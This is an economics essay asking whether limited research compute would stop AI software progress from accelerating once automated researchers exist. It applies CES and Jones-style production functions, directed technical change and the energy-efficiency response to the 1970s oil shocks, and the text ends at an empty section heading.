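# Short-run and long-run substitution when AI research is reorganized around bottlenecks

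## The compute bottleneck and the reply that research can be reorganized

AI research has two main inputs. Cognitive labour is the thinking, by people or AI systems, that goes into choosing, coding and interpreting experiments. Research compute is the computing power used to run those experiments. If AI companies build automated researchers, meaning AI systems that do the work of a human AI researcher, cognitive labour could quickly become abundant, while the supply of chips would grow only as fast as factories and data centres allow.

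Some forecasters expect this to set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software yields more and better AI systems, and progress accelerates on the same hardware. Sceptics expect a shortage of compute for experiments to stop the acceleration early. Much of their disagreement depends on how much time research organizations have to adapt. An organization that suddenly gained a million researchers would at first put them to work in the old way, and many would wait for chips. Later it might find research methods that use less compute per discovery. Economists distinguish the short-run elasticity of substitution, which describes how well one input can replace another while the technique of production stays the same, from the long-run elasticity, which also allows for finding and adopting new techniques.

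### What AI companies use compute for

A large AI developer uses compute to serve customers (inference) and to develop new models. Development includes the final training run, which produces the model the company releases, and a great deal of work that the public never sees. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes how companies run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, test ideas before committing to a large run, and train models that they never release.

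The fullest public breakdown of compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, used press reports of the company's finances to estimate that it spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and about $2 billion on inference. Epoch estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released around that time, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost roughly $500 million. On these figures, about nine-tenths of development compute, and well over half of all compute, went to something other than final training or serving users. The inputs are rough because the financial documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch had to guess how the company spread its research costs over several years.

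The pattern does not seem unique to OpenAI. Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their development compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the money spent.

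More recent figures separate development from inference but combine experiments with final training. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between development and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic used a larger share for development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Spending on experiments can also rise while final runs shrink. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's spending on development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

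Automated researchers complicate this accounting because they also run on chips. A company that has them must divide its compute between experiments and the researchers' own reasoning. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of Anthropic's development compute in one week of July 2026. That category may well include experiments that AI systems launched, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how much compute that reasoning uses.

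### The bottleneck objection

Machine learning researchers can seldom work out from theory whether a new training method will help, so they have to test it, which takes compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the leading companies as already short of compute for experiments rather than short of researchers. If that is right, adding a million researchers would mostly increase the number of experiments waiting for compute.

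A defender of the intelligence explosion can answer that clever researchers would keep up a fast pace by getting more out of each experiment. Sceptics reply that ideas get harder to find. Once researchers have made their experiments efficient, each further advance takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows if the stock of chips is fixed. There is some evidence that research needs more compute over time. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that the compute needed to develop the most compute-intensive ones doubled each year.

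If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. A sceptic can reply that near-frontier experiments are the ones that matter, and these use a sizeable fraction, such as one percent, of the compute of the largest training runs. More efficient software does not increase their number, because their size is defined by compute and the compute is fixed. Much of the dispute is about whether research needs such experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of a model to data from four AI companies. They found that cognitive labour substitutes easily for raw compute in one version, but hardly at all for near-frontier experiments in the other. They had only 27 observations and could not tell which version describes research correctly.

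The stock of chips is expected to keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The compute objection concerns a period of months or a year or two in which software would have to improve much faster than new hardware could arrive.

### The CES formula and the speed ceiling

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The one that both sides use here is the CES production function, named for its constant elasticity of substitution:

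Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the formula's ordinary use, Y is economic output, K is physical capital and L is labour. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) applies it to AI research, with Y as the pace of software progress, K as research compute and L as cognitive labour. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.

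The substitution parameter ρ governs how well one input can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. For example, if compute becomes one percent more expensive relative to researchers and laboratories respond by using 0.7 percent less compute per researcher, σ is 0.7. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 (negative ρ) and substitutes when it is above 1 (positive ρ). When σ = 1 and ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α · L^(1 − α), in which increasing either input alone can raise output without limit.

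Progress has a ceiling when the inputs are complements (ρ < 0) and compute is fixed. If K and L both equal 1 today, today's pace is also 1. As L grows without limit and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks toward zero (at ρ = −1 it is 1/L), so the labour term drops out and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = ½), this limit is 2^(−1/ρ). The limit is the speed ceiling, the fastest possible progress with unlimited cognitive labour and fixed compute, as a multiple of today's pace.

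| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times today's cognitive labour | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none |

When ρ is near zero, small changes in it change the ceiling on the pace of research enormously, but they have much less effect on the pace reached with a thousand times today's labour. A rough estimate of ρ is enough to judge whether AI research could go ten times faster, but judging whether it could go a thousand times faster requires knowing ρ to within a few hundredths, and no one can measure it that well.

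Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used the argument to forecast that a software-driven explosion would "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold if σ were 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of about 5; Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6. He could not trace the tenfold figure and suggested the ceiling as a possible basis for it. The tenfold figure is a total gain in efficiency, while the ceiling limits the speed of progress. But a low ceiling makes a small total gain more likely, because progress that cannot go much faster is soon slowed by the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

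Epoch acknowledged that the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research and allowed that the value might be 1 or higher. Its case rested on an analogy with other industries and on two looser observations. First, experimental compute and software efficiency have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter to progress. Second, decades of better programming tools have automated parts of research without dramatically accelerating science.

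The formula also assumes equal weights, meaning that one percent more compute would speed up research today exactly as much as one percent more cognitive labour. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls from about 6 to about 3; with a weight of one-third, it rises to about 16. A comment on the forum version of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, challenged the assumption by imagining today's AI companies with the same staff, but with a man and an abacus as their only computer. Applying the equal-weights formula from that starting point would imply that modern chips could speed up research only about fourfold, which is absurd. The compute available for experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in thirteen years and the workforce by three or four, so there is little reason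 to expect the two to be in balance now.

Removing the ceiling would still not guarantee an explosion. Whitfill and Wu set out the conditions with an equation for the rate at which algorithms improve:

rate of improvement = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the CES function above, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for parallel researchers duplicating one another's work, and φ describes how past progress affects the next advance. Once automated researchers exist, L grows with A, because better algorithms let more copies run on the same chips. If σ is below 1, F cannot rise above its ceiling, so explosive growth requires φ > 1. Proportional improvements would then get easier as algorithms get better, and human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. If σ equals 1, explosive growth requires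 φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute (α in the earlier formula). If σ is above 1, it requires φ + λ > 1.

The Cobb-Douglas case has no ceiling, but it lowers the effective returns to research, and the reduction is severe when compute has a heavy weight. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a weight of about two-thirds cuts those returns roughly threefold, to below the level needed for an explosion.

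### The reply that research can be reorganized

Davidson gives many reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that most economic estimates of ρ describe what happens within a year or so of a change in inputs, and studies over longer periods tend to find higher values. He borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that over the long run producers invent processes suited to the inputs they have. On this argument, millions of automated researchers would at first speed up progress only a little, as the sceptics predict. They would then reorganize research to make good use of abundant thinking, and the hard limit would disappear. Such a change takes years or decades in a factory economy, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might need only "days or weeks", so the short run would hardly be noticeable.

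This reply combines three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The reply that research can be reorganized works only if substitution improves with time. Economists can test this general claim about production by comparing short and long horizons in industries with good records. A finding that factories eventually adapt to cheap labour would support it, though AI research might be an exception.

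Substitution also has to improve by enough. An increase in ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 would be large by economists' standards, and it would raise the ceiling from 6 to 32 without removing it. How far ρ could rise in AI research depends on specific ways of saving compute. Davidson mentions running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping unpromising ones early. He adds that companies need only one good route to better AI, so the most favourable route sets the effective value of ρ. That helps his case only if at least one route can improve AI a great deal with little compute.

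The improvement also has to come quickly. If reorganizing research took two years, OpenAI would have about sixteen times as many chips by then at its recent rate of growth, and the question of what software could do without more chips would matter much less. Davidson's "days or weeks" is a conjecture about systems that did not exist when Davidson wrote. The time needed depends on more than thinking speed, because learning which new methods work may itself take experiments, and a cleverer designer doesn't make those run faster.

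Davidson estimates that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, based largely on which ceilings seem plausible. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited cognitive labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which rules out nearly all the values that economists have measured elsewhere. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He also notes that the measured values come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, which is a weak basis for predictions about increases of a thousandfold or more. The same doubt applies to his own use of the formula.

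He argues that, within his range, compute would do little to slow the early stages. The formula supports this at first. With ten times today's cognitive labour, progress runs 2.8 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0. The gap then widens, to 10 against 32 with a thousand times today's labour and 20 against 316 with a hundred thousand times.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, a tentative figure from what he called a rough research note. He defines the event as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute, in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so training would have to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. Davidson and Houlden later used a different measure in *How quick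 and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimate about a 60 percent chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten years into the same period.

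## Why substitution is easier when techniques can change

Economic theory gives several reasons why substitution should get easier over time. It gives much weaker support to the stronger idea, which Davidson borrows from Jones, that the elasticity of substitution eventually rises to 1 and the speed ceiling disappears.

### Recipes and their envelope

A technique is a particular way of doing research, and it works much like a recipe. Suppose an AI laboratory tests new training methods by giving each researcher a hundred chips. A second researcher on the same hundred chips would spend most of the day waiting for results. In the extreme case, which economists call a Leontief technique, the proportions are completely rigid:

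Y = min{bK, aL}

K is research compute and L is cognitive labour. The technique yields b units of progress per unit of compute and a units per unit of labour. Progress is the smaller of bK and aL, so labour beyond the technique's fixed ratio of labour to compute adds nothing, and the elasticity of substitution σ is zero.

Suppose the laboratory knows another recipe, in which researchers run smaller trials and several people study each result. It yields twice as much progress per unit of compute (b = 2 instead of 1) but only a quarter as much per unit of labour (a = ¼ instead of 1). With one unit of each input, the old recipe gives a pace of 1 and the new one a pace of ¼, so the laboratory doesn't use the new one. With eight units of labour and the same compute, the old recipe still gives 1 and the new one gives 2.

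A laboratory that always picks the best technique for its inputs moves along the envelope, which is the upper edge of the production curves for all the techniques it knows. The envelope never lies below the curve for today's technique, because the laboratory can always keep using that technique. The two curves meet at today's ratio of inputs, where today's technique is the best one, so the envelope bends less around that point. A production function that bends less has a higher elasticity of substitution.

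*The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2004) builds a theory of long-run production on this idea. In this theory, the textbook production function summarizes the choice among many techniques. How easily inputs substitute in the long run then depends on which techniques people have discovered, and hardly at all on how flexible each one is.

### A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour

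An earlier paper, Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, gives a formula that contains both the short run and the long run:

Y = [α(K/K\*)^ρ + (1 − α)(L/L\*)^ρ]^(1/ρ) · K\*^α · (A\*L\*)^(1 − α)

The starred quantities describe the technique. K\* and L\* are the amounts of compute and labour for which it is most "appropriate", and A\* is its general productivity. The bracket is the CES function, with ρ below zero. It equals 1 when the actual inputs match the appropriate ones, and output then depends only on the rest of the formula, which is Cobb-Douglas. The starred quantities are fixed in the short run, but in the long run they move toward the inputs the producer has.

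In this example, the weights are equal (α = ½), ρ = −1, and compute, A\* and K\* all stay at 1. Cognitive labour rises from 1 to 100, and L\* measures how far the laboratory has adapted.

| Techniques suited to | CES bracket | Cobb-Douglas part | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's ratio of labour to compute (L\* = 1) | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |
| a ratio 10 times higher (L\* = 10) | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.75 |
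| a ratio 100 times higher (L\* = 100) | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With its old techniques, the laboratory works at 1.98 times its original pace, close to its ceiling of 2. Techniques suited to ten times as much labour per unit of compute raise this to 5.75, nearly halfway to the fully adapted pace of 10. Techniques designed for a thousand times as much labour per unit of compute would also give 5.75, because the laboratory would have too few researchers for them. Adapting too far therefore reduces the pace as much as adapting too little.

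A\* does not change, so all of this gain comes from a better fit between techniques and inputs. The fully adapted laboratory gets ten times as much progress from each unit of compute and a tenth as much from each unit of labour, which is worthwhile when labour has become a hundred times more plentiful.

The example has no ceiling once the laboratory adapts, but only because the second part of the formula is Cobb-Douglas. Jones acknowledges that this choice is "somewhat arbitrary" and asks why the long-run elasticity should equal exactly 1. His reason for choosing it came from growth theory. In a standard model, an economy can grow steadily, with capital keeping a share of income, only if technical progress raises the productivity of labour alone or if production is Cobb-Douglas. The falling price of computers and other equipment suggests that progress does not raise the productivity of labour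 alone, which leaves Cobb-Douglas. There is no such steady growth to explain in an AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, so the Cobb-Douglas form needs another justification there.

### Where the Cobb-Douglas result comes from

Jones offers a justification based on how people find techniques. Each research attempt turns up a technique with random values of a and b, and the producer uses the best one found so far. Jones assumes that the two values are independent and that both follow Pareto distributions, in which very high values are rare but always possible. The chance of exceeding a high value x is proportional to x^(−p) for b and to x^(−q) for a.

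A rigid recipe produces more than some amount y only if b is greater than y/K and a is greater than y/L. Because the draws are independent, the chance of both is the product of the two chances, which is proportional to K^p · L^q · y^(−(p+q)). The expected output of the best technique after N attempts is then

E[Y] = constant · (N · K^p · L^q)^(1/(p+q))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, although every technique has an elasticity of substitution of zero. The weight on compute is p/(p + q). If high values of b are fairly common, p is low, so compute has less weight.

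Jones used a simulation to check that the result still holds when techniques are somewhat flexible. He gave each technique an elasticity of 0.5, drew about 500 techniques at a time, and recorded the best output at a random ratio of capital to labour. Over 1,000 repetitions, a one percent increase in capital per worker raised output per worker by 0.325 percent on average, close to the one-third that the theory predicts. Individual results varied widely, so a producer with a limited stock of ideas could do much better or worse than the formula predicts.

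The argument depends mostly on the Pareto assumption, which Jones explains by comparing heights with incomes. Suppose someone picks people at random and keeps track of the tallest so far. As the record rises, the chance that the next record-holder will be more than five percent taller shrinks toward zero. With incomes, the chance of beating the record by more than five percent stays about the same however high the record is, which is the defining property of a Pareto distribution. If ideas resemble incomes, searchers can keep finding techniques that beat the best one by a given percentage, but the search runs into a limit if ideas resemble heights.

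The evidence that Jones collects suggests, though not decisively, that the values of ideas are distributed like incomes, with a Pareto tail. A Pareto distribution describes the value of American patents worth more than $500,000, but a lognormal distribution seems to fit better over the whole range of patent values. The lognormal has a thinner tail, and Samuel Kortum's work, on which Jones draws, shows that growth eventually dies out when ideas are drawn from it. The other data, on such things as scientific publications, drug profits and book sales, show that a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, which is weak evidence about how far research methods can reduce the compute they need.

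Even with Pareto draws, a laboratory needs to keep searching. Any finite list of recipes has a highest b, and progress cannot exceed that b multiplied by the stock of compute, however many researchers the laboratory has. Only finding recipes with a higher b raises this limit. The problem never arises for the growing economy in Jones's model, because capital accumulates along with output. The best b discovered keeps rising there, but the b of the techniques in use is constant on average. AI research on fixed compute would have to use techniques with an ever higher b, so what steers the search for them matters a great deal.

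### Why adjustment takes time

Jones's envelope describes which techniques a producer would choose if it could change them without losing output. In *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2018), firms choose a combination of a and b from a continuous technology frontier, but they lose some output whenever they change the combination. For instance, a company that moves its customer support from telephones to a website has to redesign the work before it benefits from needing fewer staff. How quickly a firm moves from the short-run elasticity to the long-run one depends on how much output it loses by changing techniques.

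In putty-clay models, the rigidity comes from equipment. Before a firm builds a machine, it can choose among designs that use more or less labour (the putty). Once the machine is built, it needs a fixed number of workers (the clay). The economy's elasticity of substitution is therefore low while firms still use their old machines, as Jones notes in his 2003 paper, and much higher after they have replaced them.

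The analogy with AI research is loose because chips are more adaptable than machine tools. A cluster can run one large experiment this week and a thousand small ones the next. Research software, experiments already under way and the division of work between teams are probably harder to change. If so, how long reorganization takes depends more on changing these than on replacing chips.

The Le Chatelier principle is a more general result that does not depend on where the rigidity lies. Under this principle, which Paul Samuelson introduced into economics in 1947, people respond more strongly to a change in circumstances over longer periods. The best-known modern version, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, assumes that some choices cannot be changed in the short run while others can be changed at no cost. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le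 Chatelier principle*, prove that the principle holds for almost any adjustment cost, provided that a smaller change never costs more than a larger one in the same direction and that the decision-maker's choices reinforce one another.

Given the principle, it is hard to dispute that substitution improves with time, or at least gets no worse. But the principle does not determine how fast it improves or by how much. Dekel and colleagues point out that the speed depends on how steeply costs rise with the size of the change, which their theorem does not specify. The principle is consistent with a long-run response only slightly stronger than the short-run one, and with one that removes the speed ceiling.

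### How far the elasticity rises

The size of the improvement depends on the trade-off between a and b. León-Ledesma and Satchi derive an exact relation between the long-run elasticity σ_LR and the short-run elasticity σ_SR:

σ_LR = σ_SR + (1 − σ_SR)² / (1 − σ_SR − η)

The number η measures how the technology frontier curves when a and b are both on logarithmic scales. When η is zero, the frontier is a straight line, so each doubling of progress per unit of compute reduces progress per unit of labour by the same percentage. The long-run elasticity is then exactly 1, regardless of the short-run value. The percentage reduction in progress per unit of labour grows with each doubling when η is negative and shrinks when η is positive. The formula holds as long as η is below 1 − σ_SR.

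The effect is large. With a short-run elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) and equal weights, as in the hundredfold example, a constant η gives these results:

| Curvature of the frontier (η) | Long-run σ | Long-run ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no choice of technique | 0.50 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.25 | 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | none |
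| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 22 | none |

In every row except the top one, substitution is easier in the long run than in the short run. But the ceiling ranges from 4 to infinity, and the theory alone gives no reason to expect a perfectly straight frontier in AI research.

Jones gets a straight frontier because he assumes that a and b are independent. Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, drops this assumption, noting that Jones gives no reason for it. If techniques that save compute well also tend to save labour well, the best techniques are much the same for every laboratory, and one with abundant labour gains little by choosing differently. If techniques that do well on one input tend to do badly on the other, such a laboratory can find specialized techniques that suit it, and the elasticity is higher.

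For rigid recipes whose two Pareto distributions have the same exponent p, Growiec's result is σ = 1/(1 + pδ), where δ is positive when a and b tend to rise together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. With p = 2, a slight positive dependence (δ = 0.1) gives a long-run elasticity of 0.83 and brings back a ceiling of 32, while a slight negative dependence (δ = −0.1) gives an elasticity of 1.25 and no ceiling. But under negative dependence, improving either a or b increasingly means worsening the other, which limits how far the frontier can advance.

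Growiec's later paper, *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change* (2013), gives a reason to expect a long-run elasticity below 1. In the paper, each idea has many parts that all have to work, so it is only as good as its worst part. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because a cheap rubber seal failed. When ideas have very many parts, extreme successes become much rarer, even if the quality of each part follows a Pareto distribution. For several common distributions of part quality, including the Pareto, the long-run elasticity lies between 0.5 and 1.

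In that case the frontier is a straight line on ordinary scales rather than logarithmic ones. If a and b both equal 1 today and the weights are equal, the line is a + b = 2. Giving up nearly all productivity per researcher would then at most double the progress per unit of compute, so the choice of technique only doubles the speed ceiling. For ρ = −1 the ceiling rises from 2 to 4, and a hundredfold increase in labour gives a pace of 3.3, compared with 10 under the logarithmic frontier. For the manufacturing value of ρ = −0.4, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 11.3. Further research could still push the whole line outward.

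Whether this model suits AI depends on what compute-saving ideas are like. A new way of running experiments may have to work with a laboratory's data, training software and hardware, and one failure can spoil the result. Growiec also considers the opposite case, in which people make repeated attempts at simple, narrow projects and keep only the best, and the long-run elasticity is above 1. He thinks this is unrealistic for modern technology, but many automated researchers might be able to work this way on problems where each attempt takes little compute.

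Growiec (2018), in *Factor-specific technology choice*, proves for a broad class of production functions that choosing among techniques makes substitution easier, with two exceptions. One is a technique that is already Cobb-Douglas, which leaves nothing to gain. The other is a menu without a trade-off, where the technique with the highest b also has the highest a. Every laboratory would already be using that technique, so a laboratory with a million new researchers would have nothing better to switch to, however much time it had.

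### When every technique needs some compute

The sceptics' case is strongest if research requires some minimum of compute that no method can avoid. In the recipe formula, this means that b, a technique's progress per unit of compute, has a maximum. With unlimited labour, a CES technique reaches a speed equal to its own ceiling multiplied by b. The long-run ceiling is therefore the short-run ceiling times the largest factor by which any technique can raise b.

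In the hundredfold example, suppose no technique exists for labour-to-compute ratios above ten times today's. The best available technique then raises b by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. With a hundred times the labour, the laboratory reaches a pace of 5.75, and can never exceed 6.3. If there were no way to raise b, the long-run ceiling would be the same as the short-run one. This could be nearly true if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, for which Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity near zero.

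A limit of this kind is hard to detect in advance. Until the laboratory reaches it, the laboratory can respond to each increase in labour by switching to a better-suited technique, and production looks Cobb-Douglas. Beyond the limit, the elasticity falls to that of the last technique. Someone who measured substitution while labour rose tenfold could correctly find a long-run elasticity of 1, but applying that estimate to a thousandfold increase could be badly wrong.

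By the same calculation, raising the ceiling from the manufacturing figure of about 5.7 to 30 would require proponents to find techniques that yield roughly five times as much progress per unit of compute. They would need about 180 times as much to reach a ceiling of 1,000.

In his note for Forethought, Davidson argues that no absolute minimum exists. He imagines an unlimited number of AI systems doing the arithmetic of a neural network by reasoning, which would replace the experiment entirely. He offers this only as a toy example and agrees that it would not work in practice. Automated researchers also run on chips, and doing the arithmetic this way would use far more computing power than running the experiment.

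### One good route may be enough

Davidson makes a more practical argument for a high long-run elasticity. The CES formula with ρ below zero is a "weakest link" model, in which a shortage of one input holds back everything. He proposes a "strongest link" model, in which several routes could lead to much better AI and only one has to avoid the compute bottleneck. Besides experiments that use less compute, he suggests better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and a data flywheel, in which AI systems produce data that helps train better ones.

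Choosing among research routes is a choice among techniques on a larger scale. Each route has its own production function, and a laboratory with abundant labour shifts toward the route that uses labour best. As labour grows without limit, a route with no ceiling on its output eventually overtakes every route that has one, even if it looks unpromising today.

An alternative route's current productivity matters as well as its elasticity. Suppose the main route has ρ = −1 and a pace of 1, while an alternative is Cobb-Douglas but only five percent as productive at today's inputs. With a hundred times the labour, the main route's pace is 1.98 and the alternative's is 0.5. The alternative overtakes the main route only after labour has grown about 1,600-fold, and it reaches a pace of 50 with a millionfold increase. Such a route could eventually remove the ceiling but contribute almost nothing during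 the early months of an intelligence explosion.

The argument also assumes that progress on one route can substitute for progress on the others. Better scaffolding may bring large gains for a while, but further gains may then require a more capable underlying model, which takes training experiments to develop. A data flywheel may also require large training runs to find out which data help. If the routes depend on one another in this way, they are parts of one complex idea, as in Growiec's model, and the slowest limits overall progress. Davidson's case is stronger if at least one route can yield large gains without progress on the others.

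## How scarcity directs invention toward saving the scarce input

A laboratory choosing among known techniques can save only as much compute as the best of them allows. To save more, it has to invent new techniques, and prices may encourage it to do so. The British economist John Hicks suggested in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices prompts invention "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive", an idea economists call induced innovation. If automated researchers made thinking cheap while compute stayed scarce, the theory predicts that laboratories would look for ways to save compute.

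### Why inventors would favour the scarce input

In 1960 the economist Wilfred Salter objected that a firm wants to cut its total costs, not any particular one. A dollar saved on wages is worth as much as a dollar saved on fuel, even if fuel has just doubled in price.

Charles Kennedy and other economists of the 1960s had an answer, which Acemoglu (2014) reviews in *Localized and Biased Technologies*. Applied to AI research, it starts from the rate at which better technology lowers costs:

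rate of cost reduction = s · g_K + (1 − s) · g_L

Here s is compute's share of total costs, and g_K and g_L are the growth rates of compute productivity and cognitive labour productivity. Faster growth in one means slower growth in the other, because both draw on the same research effort. A larger s makes it worthwhile for a firm that cares only about total cost to shift effort toward compute, because a one percent improvement saves more when it applies to a larger share of costs.

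Scarcity raises compute's share only if the inputs are complements (σ below 1), because the price of compute then rises by a larger percentage than its relative use falls. In the earlier example with equal weights and ρ = −1, making either input one percent more productive initially speeds up research by half a percent. After cognitive labour has grown a hundredfold, making compute one percent more productive speeds up research by 0.99 percent, while doing the same for labour speeds it up by 0.01 percent.

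The models of the 1960s did not explain why a profit-seeking firm would behave this way. A firm that chose both its inputs and their productivity would face increasing returns, since doubling both would quadruple its output, and a competitive market cannot accommodate such firms. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, solved the problem by separating inventors from producers. In his model, inventors hold monopolies on new machines and earn more from machines that suit one input or the other for two reasons. The price effect favours the scarce input, because whatever it produces sells at a higher price. The market-size effect favours the abundant input, because more of it is available to use the machines. If existing technology stays the same, the profit from compute-saving inventions relative to labour-saving ones is proportional to

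(K/L)^(−1/σ) · (K/L) = (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The first factor is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. When labour grows a hundredfold and compute stays fixed, the formula gives these results:

| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative profit from saving compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 10,000 | ÷ 100 | × 100 |
| 0.7 | × 720 | ÷ 100 | × 7.2 |
| 1 | × 100 | ÷ 100 | unchanged |
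| 2 | × 10 | ÷ 100 | ÷ 10 |

The incentive to save compute is therefore strongest where the bottleneck is worst. An AI laboratory can respond to this incentive without a market in inventions, because managers can assign researchers to the problem and the laboratory keeps much of the benefit. But a compute-saving method may not exist, even when the incentive is strong.

Past research may also make it harder for a laboratory to find ways to save a scarce input. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that technical progress improves the techniques people are using, and perhaps similar ones, but does little for very different techniques. AI companies have worked for years with rapidly growing clusters, so they have probably learned more about using large amounts of compute well than about managing with very little, and automated researchers would inherit that knowledge.

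### What the oil shocks did to energy use

Energy is one of the most closely studied scarce inputs. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, find that American firms could hardly replace energy with capital and labour in the short run. They also find that energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

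*Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012), an early version of the work that explains the method in detail, treats American output as a CES combination of fossil energy and a bundle of capital and labour. For any assumed elasticity, the data on output, energy use and energy's share of income imply how productive energy was in each year. The best estimate is the elasticity that makes this productivity change most smoothly, because technology does not swing sharply from year to year. That estimate was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127. An elasticity of 0.8 would mean that energy productivity rose by more than 50,000 percent between 1980 and 1998 and then collapsed. The productivity series is smooth only when the elasticity is below about 0.05.

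Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, use quarterly data from 1976 to 2022 to study how firms responded when disruptions to oil supply, or news about it, changed the price of energy for reasons unrelated to technology. They estimate an elasticity of 0.026, close to the 0.021 that Hassler and colleagues found with a different method in their 2021 paper. With an elasticity that low, doubling the relative price of energy reduces its use relative to other inputs by about 2 percent.

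Over longer periods, however, energy-saving technology has improved faster when fuel prices rose. In the 2012 estimates, it improved by only 0.15 percent a year from 1949 to 1973, while fossil fuel was getting cheaper. The rate rose to 3.69 percent a year between 1973 and 1981, fell to 1.80 percent as prices declined between 1982 and 1998, and recovered to 2.35 percent when prices rose again. American energy use per worker has fallen since the early 1970s, but *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) shows that energy use adjusted for efficiency kept pace with output. Production still depended on the services energy provides, but got them from less fuel per worker.

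The response began within a few years, but its effects built up slowly. Growth of 3.69 percent a year raises energy productivity by about a third in eight years. At the 1973 to 2009 average of 2.44 percent, doubling it takes 29 years. By comparison, raising the manufacturing speed ceiling to 30 would require compute to become five times as productive.

Scarcity was only one cause of the improvement. Känzig and Williamson find that energy-saving technology responds to price shocks after a lag, but these shocks explain only about a third of its variation even after eight years. Most of the rest came from advances unrelated to energy prices, especially in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the United States introduced efficiency programmes such as Energy Star.

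### Inventing quickly and adopting slowly

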